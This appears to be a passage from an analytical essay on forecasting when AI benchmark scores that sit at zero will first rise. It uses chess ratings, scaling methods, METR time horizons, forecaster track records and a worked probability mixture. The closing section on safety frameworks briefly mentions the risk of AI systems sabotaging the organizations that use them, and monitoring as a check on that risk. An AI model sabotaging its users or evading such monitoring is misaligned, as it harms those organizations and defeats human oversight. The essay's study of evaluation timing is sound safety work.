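At fourfold growth, the warning is about six months to a year. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance where in that range it would fall, because how early each prediction became accurate can be seen only from the later models' results. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones also narrowly failed.

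The warning covers only the start of the rise. Snell and colleagues chose the hinge to mark that point clearly, not to predict what follows. Forecasting when a model will solve half the problems would require a separate estimate of the slope, and the rise to 50% could easily take longer than the warning period.

Models also differ in their training data, not just in compute. The second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, began to improve on MMLU at a weaker level of general language ability than the first. The method correctly predicted this order from small models of both versions, but a forecaster who had seen only the first version would have predicted the second's improvement too late. A new architecture or training method could cause a similar error, and Snell and colleagues did not test either.

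They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the hinge. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have produced, or it may bring out an ability the model already has, in which case the zero score was due to weak elicitation.

### Long tasks for agents

None of these forecasting tests involved agents from 2025 or 2026 on tasks that take a person many hours. Kazdan and colleagues assume a fixed success rate per attempt and exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures. Patel and colleagues say they haven't tried proxy metrics on agents, and Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills.

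The compute and expert time required are another obstacle. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, a thousand attempts at the simulated company network could use 100 billion tokens. A fine-tuning set of 300 solved examples, each taking an expert 20 hours, would need 6,000 hours of work, or about three years for one person. Testers could reuse successful runs by stronger models, but none exist for a capability that still scores zero.

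An expert's record of a long task is also a poorer reference than a written solution. Once the agent acts differently from the expert, the files and messages it sees may no longer match the expert's, so its later choices could be sensible and still look wrong by comparison.

Milestones are the most practical of these measurements for agents, since each run is shorter and a few dozen can be enough.

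## Can results on other tasks show when the first successes will come?

Finer measurements of a hard task require many attempts, a known solution or a lot of expert time. Results on easier tasks take less work to get, and developers publish many of them. Researchers forecast from these results by placing AI systems and tasks on one scale of ability and difficulty. A system that improves on easier tasks moves up this scale even while it scores zero on the hard task.

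### Computer chess

Chess has had such a scale for decades. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how many points one player will take from the other, with a draw worth half a point. The usual formula, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400))

where x is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the logistic S-curve, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. A player who loses every game can't get a rating from those games unless someone patches the formula. But chess programs that had no chance against a champion could still play weaker people, and they got their ratings by playing opponents who already had one, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of sample computer chess systems and their equivalent ratings over time* (2005).

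The last column of the table gives the expected score against a player rated 2800, about the level of a modern world champion.

| Year | Program | Rating | Expected score against 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | 0.001% |
| 1967 | MacHack | 1523 | 0.06% |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | About 2190 | 3% |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Over 2700 | At least 36% |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 64% |

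The first and last ratings come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which warns that the early figures are poorly sourced. MacHack's rating comes from a ChessBase history by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, and Deep Blue's comes from Moravec's *Robot* (1998). The figure for Chess 4.7 is a rough estimate from its six-game match against David Levy, an International Master rated 2380. The program lost the match but won one game and drew another, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). If they played all six games, it scored 25%, which corresponds to a rating about 190 points below Levy's.

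In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue became the first chess program to win a tournament-speed game against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won a match against him in 1997. A forecaster who counted only wins against champions would have recorded only zeros for about forty years, even though the programs' ratings rose by roughly 1,900 points in that time.

Extrapolating the ratings would have given a wide range of dates for the first win, while the wins alone gave no date. A straight line through the 1957 and 1967 ratings rises by 72 points a year and reaches 2800 in about 1985. Schaeffer puts programs at roughly 1400 in 1970, when MacHack did not enter the first computer tournament, and a line from 1957 through that figure reaches 2800 in 2000. A line from MacHack to Chess 4.7 reaches it in 1988. These dates are for an even match. The first win should come earlier, since a player rated 2600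 already has an expected score of 24% against one rated 2800. Two of the three forecasts were about ten years too early, and the third was a few years too late.

Extrapolating the ratings worked better over a shorter period. In 1968, the AI researcher John McCarthy bet Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. The line through the 1957 and 1967 ratings predicts a program rated about 2320 in 1978. That program would have been a slight underdog against Levy, so the bet was reasonable, although McCarthy lost it.

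Chess was a favourable case, partly because the ratings rose fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress in the year-end best ratings on a Swedish list of chess programs. Chess was also favourable because programs played the same game against weaker opponents as against the champion, whereas the easier tasks in AI testing may have little in common with the hard one.

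### Common factors in many benchmarks

In AI testing, easier benchmarks can take the place of weaker opponents. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 language models on common benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models.

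One such average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The researchers interpret the largest component as general ability. The other two mainly reflect reasoning and programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components, its predicted score on a new task is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

The researchers estimate the constants β and α separately for each task, from models that have already attempted it. The β values measure how much each component matters for the task, and α shifts the curve according to how hard the task is.

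They tested this on four BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores.

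The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, including word unscrambling, where partial-credit scores had been a poor guide to accuracy. They were also much better than predictions from training compute, which some model families use more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024, and in September the curves also fitted some newer models well that had come out since then. In another test, the team predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models.

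These results show that some apparent jumps were predictable in 2024, but they don't show that the method works when every model scores zero. Some of the weak models scored slightly above chance, and those scores determined where the curve began to rise. When Ruan and colleagues tried newer, harder benchmarks, they picked ones on which some models already scored above a trivial level. With only zeros to fit, we can't estimate which components matter for the task, or how much they must increase before a model succeeds.

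The method predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others. To get a date, a forecaster also has to predict when a model with high enough component values will exist.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Few models have scores on every benchmark, because developers stop reporting old tests that have become too easy. The Rosetta Stone paper deals with the missing scores by estimating ability and difficulty together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness by finding the values for which the S-curve best fits these scores.

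This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one. B's two scores connect the benchmarks, so the method can compare A with C although they never took the same one. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

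The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The method estimated abilities without using dates, so it did not assume this steady rise. But the rate may have risen in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived.

To estimate when models will first succeed on a particular benchmark, a forecaster also needs to know its difficulty. Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.65 and fails all 100 tasks in a new test. Its expected score is then probably below 3%, which puts the benchmark's difficulty at least 3.5/a units above the model's ability, where a is the steepness. If a is 4, the gap is at least 0.9 units, or 1.6 years of progress at 0.55 units a year. If a is 2, the gap is at least 1.75 units, or 3.2 years. An all-zero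 result can't show which steepness is right and sets no upper limit on the gap, so the scale can give only a minimum for the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI uses the same approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive and reports on a different scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the best score as 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for the period since September 2024.

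While the index rose at roughly this rate, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. In March 2026, even someone who knew the index's exact future path couldn't have predicted when that rise would happen without knowing how hard ARC-AGI-3 was.

### Time horizons

One way around this problem is to measure difficulty without any AI results. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task. It runs each model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software and related technical work, and fits an S-curve to the successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With t for the length of a task and h for the horizon, the curve is

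success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an ordinary logistic curve if one measures task length on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can put in any length, including one that no model has managed, and read off a success rate.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, which makes k about 0.86. The formula then predicts a 12% success rate on a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, also gives 50% at 16 hours but predicts only 0.1% at 160 hours. A few dozen attempts at 160-hour tasks could show which prediction is closer, but only if someone has built such tasks and measured how long people take on them.

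METR's main difficulty is now a shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's suite can therefore no longer rank the strongest systems. This is a measurement ceiling, the opposite of the floor that occurs when models score zero.

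The measured trend also depends on the period. In METR's January figures, horizons doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The table shows how the doubling time affects the forecast for the 160-hour task, starting from a 16-hour horizon in mid-March 2026. Reaching a 160-hour horizon takes log₂(160/16), or 3.3, doublings. Under the half-life model, a 10% success rate on the task needs a 48-hour horizon, which takes 1.6 doublings.

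| Doubling time | 50% success | 10% success under the half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| 4 months | April 2027 | September 2026 |
| 196 days | December 2027 | January 2027 |

On METR's own curve, the model would already have passed 10% in March 2026. The choice of curve therefore matters as much as the doubling time when forecasting the first success. The starting point matters too, because "at least 16 hours" could mean 32, which would make every date one doubling time earlier.

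Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predict METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale. Their trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. This is some evidence that the two scales measure much the same thing. They extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

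### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a single scale to predict AI agents' benchmark scores at future dates. They took models' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They extended the leading models' ratings along a straight line over time, then used an S-curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score.

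Before the forecasts were made, six methods were tested on older data from 38 models. Each method was fitted to earlier releases and checked on later ones. Predicting Elo from release date, and then the benchmark score from Elo, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from release date. Using the largest principal component instead of Elo reduced the error to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of these checks covered only two months, so they are weak evidence about longer forecasts.

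The forecasts for January 2026 covered three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for software, Cybench for hacking and RE-Bench for AI research engineering. For two of them, the researchers made separate forecasts for a simple agent program and for the best publicly known set-up.

| Benchmark | Simple agent program | Best public set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
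| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | – |

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave the best score as 80.9%. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtests. Faults in the benchmark may have contributed to the error. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect system would score 100%, but OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. A system that solved only the other problems would score about 84%.

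The forecast of 54% was for a simple program with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run, so the best public score can't test it. Results already differed widely between set-ups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the problems with the simple program and 62% with the best public one. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts also depend on the set-up, so a score from a different program or with more attempts wouldn't test them either.

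The SWE-bench result is encouraging for forecasts of agents, but SWE-bench scores were already in the middle of the S-curve when the researchers made their prediction. Uncertainty grows quickly with less data. For RE-Bench, the researchers had results from only eight models, and their 95% interval for when agents would match the human expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Can one number stand for ability?

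All these methods compress many skills into one number or a few. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much information this loses, using scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. He had complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use.

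One factor dominated, and the four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu then removed each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The linear methods that predicted best did better with three factors than with one, reducing the squared error by about 4% of the variation in scores, but methods based on decision trees did better with one. A single number therefore seems to leave out some information, though not much on tests that current models can partly do.

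This is only limited reassurance about a test on which every model scores zero, because such an analysis can't include a test whose scores don't vary. The models' release dates also accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so skills may look more closely connected than they are. If developers find a training method that improves only some of those skills, the others will no longer rise with them.

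There is also little data linking the scales. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 26 systems with a horizon were closed, and most closed systems had no published compute estimate. A forecaster predicting horizons from compute therefore has very few examples, and they are not a representative sample.

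Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's horizon measurements on seven systems that had both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If that ratio held generally, a four-month doubling time on the old version would become about 3.3 months on the new one, without any change in the models. With only seven systems, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from almost no difference between the versions to a considerably larger difference than the estimate. Costa chose the sample himself, so his percentages don't describe all AI systems. Within that sample, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR, so any error in METR's tasks or methods would affect many of them at once.

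A more basic problem is that the hard task may need a skill that none of the easier tasks test. A single difficulty scale can then fail badly, as it did on ARC-AGI-2. Under the formula above, with k at 0.86, a model with a 60-minute horizon, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, should succeed on about 89% of five-minute tasks. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles take people about five minutes, but the best language model scored 3.0% in May 2025. Human working time was evidently a poor measure of how hard those puzzles were for AI, and results on METR's mostly technical tasks would not have shown this.

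Even in chess, a single rating could hide a difference of this kind. Another ChessBase article analysed 742 games between leading programs and people over fifteen years. Overall, the programs gained about 30 Elo points a year, but the pattern changed when the analyst separated opponents rated above 2550 from the rest. The article argued that computers would not inevitably surpass humans, and Rybka's rating showed by 2006 that this was wrong. It was still sensible to check results against the strongest opponents separately, because those games were the closest available evidence of how programs would do against the champion.

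Forecasters can make the same check with benchmarks. If models with similar overall ability score very differently on the tasks most like the hard one, those tasks probably depend on something the general index doesn't measure, and their own trend is a better guide than the index. If models score zero even on these similar tasks, a date predicted from the general index rests on the untested assumption that the hard task needs only more of the abilities that models already have.

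## What should a forecast for a capability at zero contain?

Forecasters have predicted scores on several hard benchmarks, and enough of those predictions can now be compared with actual scores to show how people tend to go wrong. Scores on most of the benchmarks were well above zero when the forecasters made their predictions. Some of the largest errors were on the few benchmarks where scores were close to zero.

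### How forecasters have done

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best AI scores at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results from 421 respondents. Half of those who answered a question about timelines expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so this group was more inclined than most to predict fast progress. The table compares four of their forecasts with two from other groups.

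| Benchmark and date | Best score when people forecast | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | About 7% | 14% | 33% on one problem set |
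| MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups happened to cancel. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 24%. This was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, when scores were near zero. According to Epoch AI, that earlier median was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median after the announcement was about 10 points above it.

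Scores on Cybench were well above zero from the start, yet the median forecast was 20 points too low. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that o1 had scored 45% in a US government test. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, they would have predicted about 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error.

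LiveCodeBench Pro Hard started near zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that experts were substantially underestimating progress. But a reader commented that the baseline came from only 15 problems. The four best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and when many models take the test, the best score is more likely to be a lucky one. The experts certainly underestimated the best score, which is what they were asked to predict. They probably also underestimated the models' ability, but by less than the scores suggest.

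In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in which year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had given it 2.3%. A medal is an all-or-nothing milestone, so the record stayed at zero until the first success. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no system had reached gold but the baseline was already high.

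The largest error in the table is on MATH. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group created the benchmark, ran a contest with professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a result of 50.3% came out on the day the question closed. The error would have been much smaller if the deadline had been one day earlier. But a group with a strong record, which Steinhardt had paid for a separate forecast, had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

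Of these questions, only LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the Olympiad medal and FrontierMath before o3 began at or very near zero. MATH began low, but models were already solving some of its problems. Forecasters underestimated progress on all four. The sample is small, though, and organizers tend to ask about benchmarks where they expect progress.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. In Steinhardt's contest, they predicted 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, but progress was slower. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the AI Digest survey had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% easily in 2025, and blames this partly on giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

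Some quantities outside AI research stayed near zero when forecasters expected them to rise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, and it reached about 0.6%. None of the published AI results from these contests concerns a benchmark that stayed at zero, so we can't tell from them how often forecasters wrongly predict that scores on such a benchmark will rise.

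On the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For a score that has always been zero, both rules predict zero forever, so they will be right until the score first rises, which is the change the forecast is meant to predict.

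### Judging a task by its difficulty

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but is the wrong method for tasks it can't do at all. For example, he quotes a 2013 economics paper that tied automation to a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, a view that deep learning soon made obsolete. He also shows a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which includes neither programming nor mathematics.

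Erdil proposes starting from the resources a task requires. The human brain shows that certain resources are enough for any mental task people can do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or until about age 30, that adds up to 10²⁴ operations of "training" on whatever data the person encounters. The brain also needs a learning algorithm, which Erdil argues must be smaller than 100 megabytes because the genome is no larger. He also argues that evolution used far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find this algorithm, because of physical limits on useful computation.

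On most tasks, developers can already match the brain's computing speed, training compute and data. The algorithm is what they lack, so Erdil asks how much computing it will take to find one. He assumes that the answer is equally likely to lie at any power of ten between what people have used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. He expects the total used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three powers of ten. Starting from 10³⁰, this gives

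chance by 2030 = 3/(45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can use more training compute to make up for a worse algorithm.

The main objection is that the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The 20% falls to 16% if the starting point is 10²⁶, or to 13% if growth is hundredfold instead of thousandfold. The upper limit matters more. 10⁴⁵ is a ceiling on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what researchers need. If they search much more efficiently and the limit is 10³⁶, the chance is 50%. No data support giving every power of ten the same weight. It is also doubtful that operations are the right measure of a search that takes place partly in researchers' heads.

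The calculation also concerns human-level AI in general, while most forecasters want to know about one task, which may need much less. For them, it is mainly a reason not to treat a zero as permanent when people can do the task with modest resources. Erdil's approach also suggests that AI will first succeed at tasks where it has plenty of data and people have no especially efficient algorithm, so he expects it to manage scientific reasoning before perception and movement. The argument doesn't apply to a task that nobody can do, such as predicting coin tosses, because no human performance shows that the task is possible.

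### A mixture of explanations

When checks on a score of zero leave several explanations open, a forecaster can give each explanation a weight and a chance of success. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% weight to a measurement floor, where ability is rising but the test can't show it yet. If this explanation is right, the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the score will leave zero within a year. A missing method, as in Montezuma's Revenge before exploration bonuses, gets a weight of 30% and a 15% chance. The remaining 10% goes to no change, which covers impossible tasks and faults that nobody will fix, and its chance is zero. The forecast is the weighted average:

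0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0 = 34.5%

Now suppose the score is still zero after half a year. If the chance of leaving zero is constant over time, the chance of staying there for half a year is the square root of the chance of staying for a full year. Multiplying each weight by its half-year chance and dividing by the sum of the products gives the new weights.

| Explanation | Old weight | Chance of half a year at zero | Product | New weight |
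|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement floor | 60% | √0.50 = 70.7% | 42.4% | 53% |
| Missing method | 30% | √0.85 = 92.2% | 27.7% | 35% |
| No change | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 12% |

The products add up to 80%, which means that the forecaster expected a flat half-year with 80% probability. An outcome this likely can't change the forecast much. With the new weights, the chance of leaving zero in the next twelve months is 32%, down from 34.5%. A longer flat stretch has a larger effect:

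| Time at zero since the first forecast | Measurement floor | Missing method | No change | Chance of leaving zero in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 34.5% |
| 6 months | 53% | 35% | 12% | 32% |
| 1 year | 46% | 39% | 15% | 29% |
| 2 years | 32% | 46% | 21% | 23% |
| 5 years | 7% | 53% | 40% | 12% |

The assumption of a constant rate doesn't suit a measurement floor very well, because success should become more likely each year if ability is rising towards the level of the task. Suppose the chance of success under this explanation is 50% in the first year and 80% in each later year. After one year at zero, the weights are the same as in the table, but the forecast for the next year rises to 42%. After a second year at zero, it falls to 21%. So one year at zero can raise the forecast for the next year, even though it makes the measurement floor a less likely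 explanation. A forecaster should decide in advance which pattern to expect, because it is tempting afterwards to read any flat stretch as support for the original view.

Different inputs matter for short and long forecasts. The next table returns to constant rates and changes one thing at a time.

| Assumptions | Leaves zero within 1 year | Leaves zero within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 34.5% | 84% |
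| Weights of floor and missing method swapped (30%, 60%, 10%) | 24% | 78% |
| Weights of missing method and no change swapped (60%, 10%, 30%) | 31.5% | 68% |
| Yearly chance under a floor is 25%, not 50% | 19.5% | 81% |
| Yearly chance with a missing method is 5%, not 15% | 31.5% | 72% |

The one-year forecast depends mostly on how likely it is that the zero reflects a measurement floor and how soon ability will rise above that floor. These factors hardly matter over ten years, because a rising ability will almost certainly have produced scores above zero by then. The ten-year forecast depends mainly on the probability of no change and how quickly researchers will find missing methods. Two people can therefore agree about next year and disagree strongly about the next decade, or the reverse.

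Finer measurements can move the weights much faster than another zero can. Suppose success rates on the task's milestones rose during the flat half-year, and such a rise was four times as likely under a measurement floor as under either other explanation. The weight on the floor would then go from 53% to 82%, and the one-year forecast from 32% to 43%, whereas the half-year of zeros had lowered the forecast by only about three points.

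### What to state

A forecast should define exactly what would count as success, including which AI systems are eligible. "Any publicly available model" is much more likely to succeed by a given date than one company's next release. The forecast should also specify the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts. For example, AI Digest didn't count o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts and the forecasting question allowed only one.

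The version of the test and the organization running it can matter as much. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast year, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. Respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. A forecast also needs a rule for what happens if the test disappears. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, and the question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

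The threshold for leaving zero should be high enough that a system can't reach it by luck or by solving one easy task. On a test of 100 tasks, a forecaster might require at least five successes in each of two runs. A system that solves each task 1% of the time would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of passing the first run.

A forecast should state the chance that the score leaves zero separately from how fast it will improve afterwards. Suppose one forecaster gives a 34.5% chance that the score leaves zero within a year, and a 40% chance that it then passes 50% within another year. A colleague gives 80% and 17%. Both put the chance of the whole sequence at about 14%, but once the score leaves zero, the first forecaster should expect it to pass 50% within another year with a probability of 40%, and the colleague with a probability of only 17%. Past rates of improvement vary a lot, even on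 a single benchmark. FrontierMath went from 2% to a reported 24% within about a month of its release, then took the following year to reach 40.7%.

A range of dates is more informative than a single one. In the original mixture, with constant rates, there is a 10% chance of leaving zero within about three months, 50% within 21 months and 80% within seven years. The chance never exceeds 90%, because the forecaster gave 10% to no change. A forecast of "probably in 21 months" would leave out the real chances that success comes this quarter or never comes. Some tools also restrict the range forecasters can give. Hypermind's interface capped the width of distributions on some questions, which may have made forecasters look more confident than they were.

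Finally, the forecaster should name the observations that would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. A complete forecast might read as follows:

*On version 1 of this 100-task accounting test, there is a 34.5% chance that some publicly available model will solve at least five tasks, in each of two runs, by the end of next year. Each model gets the standard harness, 10 million tokens and one attempt per task. If it happens, there is a 40% chance that the best score will pass 50% within a further year. If no model gets past the third milestone in the next six months, the first figure falls to 25%. If any model finishes a task after a hint at that milestone, it rises to 50%.*

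Forecasters can check each part of this forecast, starting after six months. One forecast can't show whether 34.5% was a good estimate, so forecasters need to make many and record the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to people who have done well. Forecasters may improve with this kind of feedback. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he had expected. The case for applying these weights to distant questions is weaker, because accuracy on short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

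### When a safety decision depends on a zero

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, and a model's failure on these tests can be a reason to release it with fewer safeguards. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. This condition is sensible, but a score of zero can't show that a model meets it, because the score doesn't measure how far the model is from those thresholds.

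Anthropic has since made its rules less specific. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For the risk that AI systems sabotage the organizations using them, this argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on what the systems can't do. As that risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring and restrictions on what the systems can access. This flexibility lets evaluators use milestones and other new evidence, but it also gives developers more room to decide what a zero means after seeing it.

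OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company tests for these with automated procedures and in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it announced in September 2026 that the model did reach that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. The company was already rewriting the framework by then, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August. Because OpenAI had treated the possibility of a Critical rating as a reason for caution, it had some time to prepare stronger safeguards.

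An earlier case suggests that partial results can give useful warning. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (quoted by Binksmith and colleagues). AI Digest's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a High level of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk by the end of that year. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, though OpenAI had since changed its categories and Binksmith and colleagues had expected the question to have no clear answer.

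The mixture can help decide how often to retest. With the weights and constant rates of the original example, the chance that a capability rises above zero unnoticed between tests is about 5% if evaluators test every six weeks, 11% if they test every three months and 20% if they test every six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes evaluation results in its models' system cards, but if these reports were its only checks and the illustrative numbers were right, a capability now at zero would have a 20% chance of emerging during a six-month interval and going unnoticed until the next report.

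Evaluators should retest on a fixed schedule and also after further training, a better harness or a large increase in the token budget, because models and their tools improve at irregular intervals. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that an earlier version had failed a month before. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method gave warning over a two- to fourfold increase in training compute, which suggests retesting before compute doubles.

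The safety margin has to cover everything that could happen before new safeguards are working. In log-odds, a simple rule is

margin = yearly rise × (time to next test + time to install safeguards) + possible gain from better elicitation

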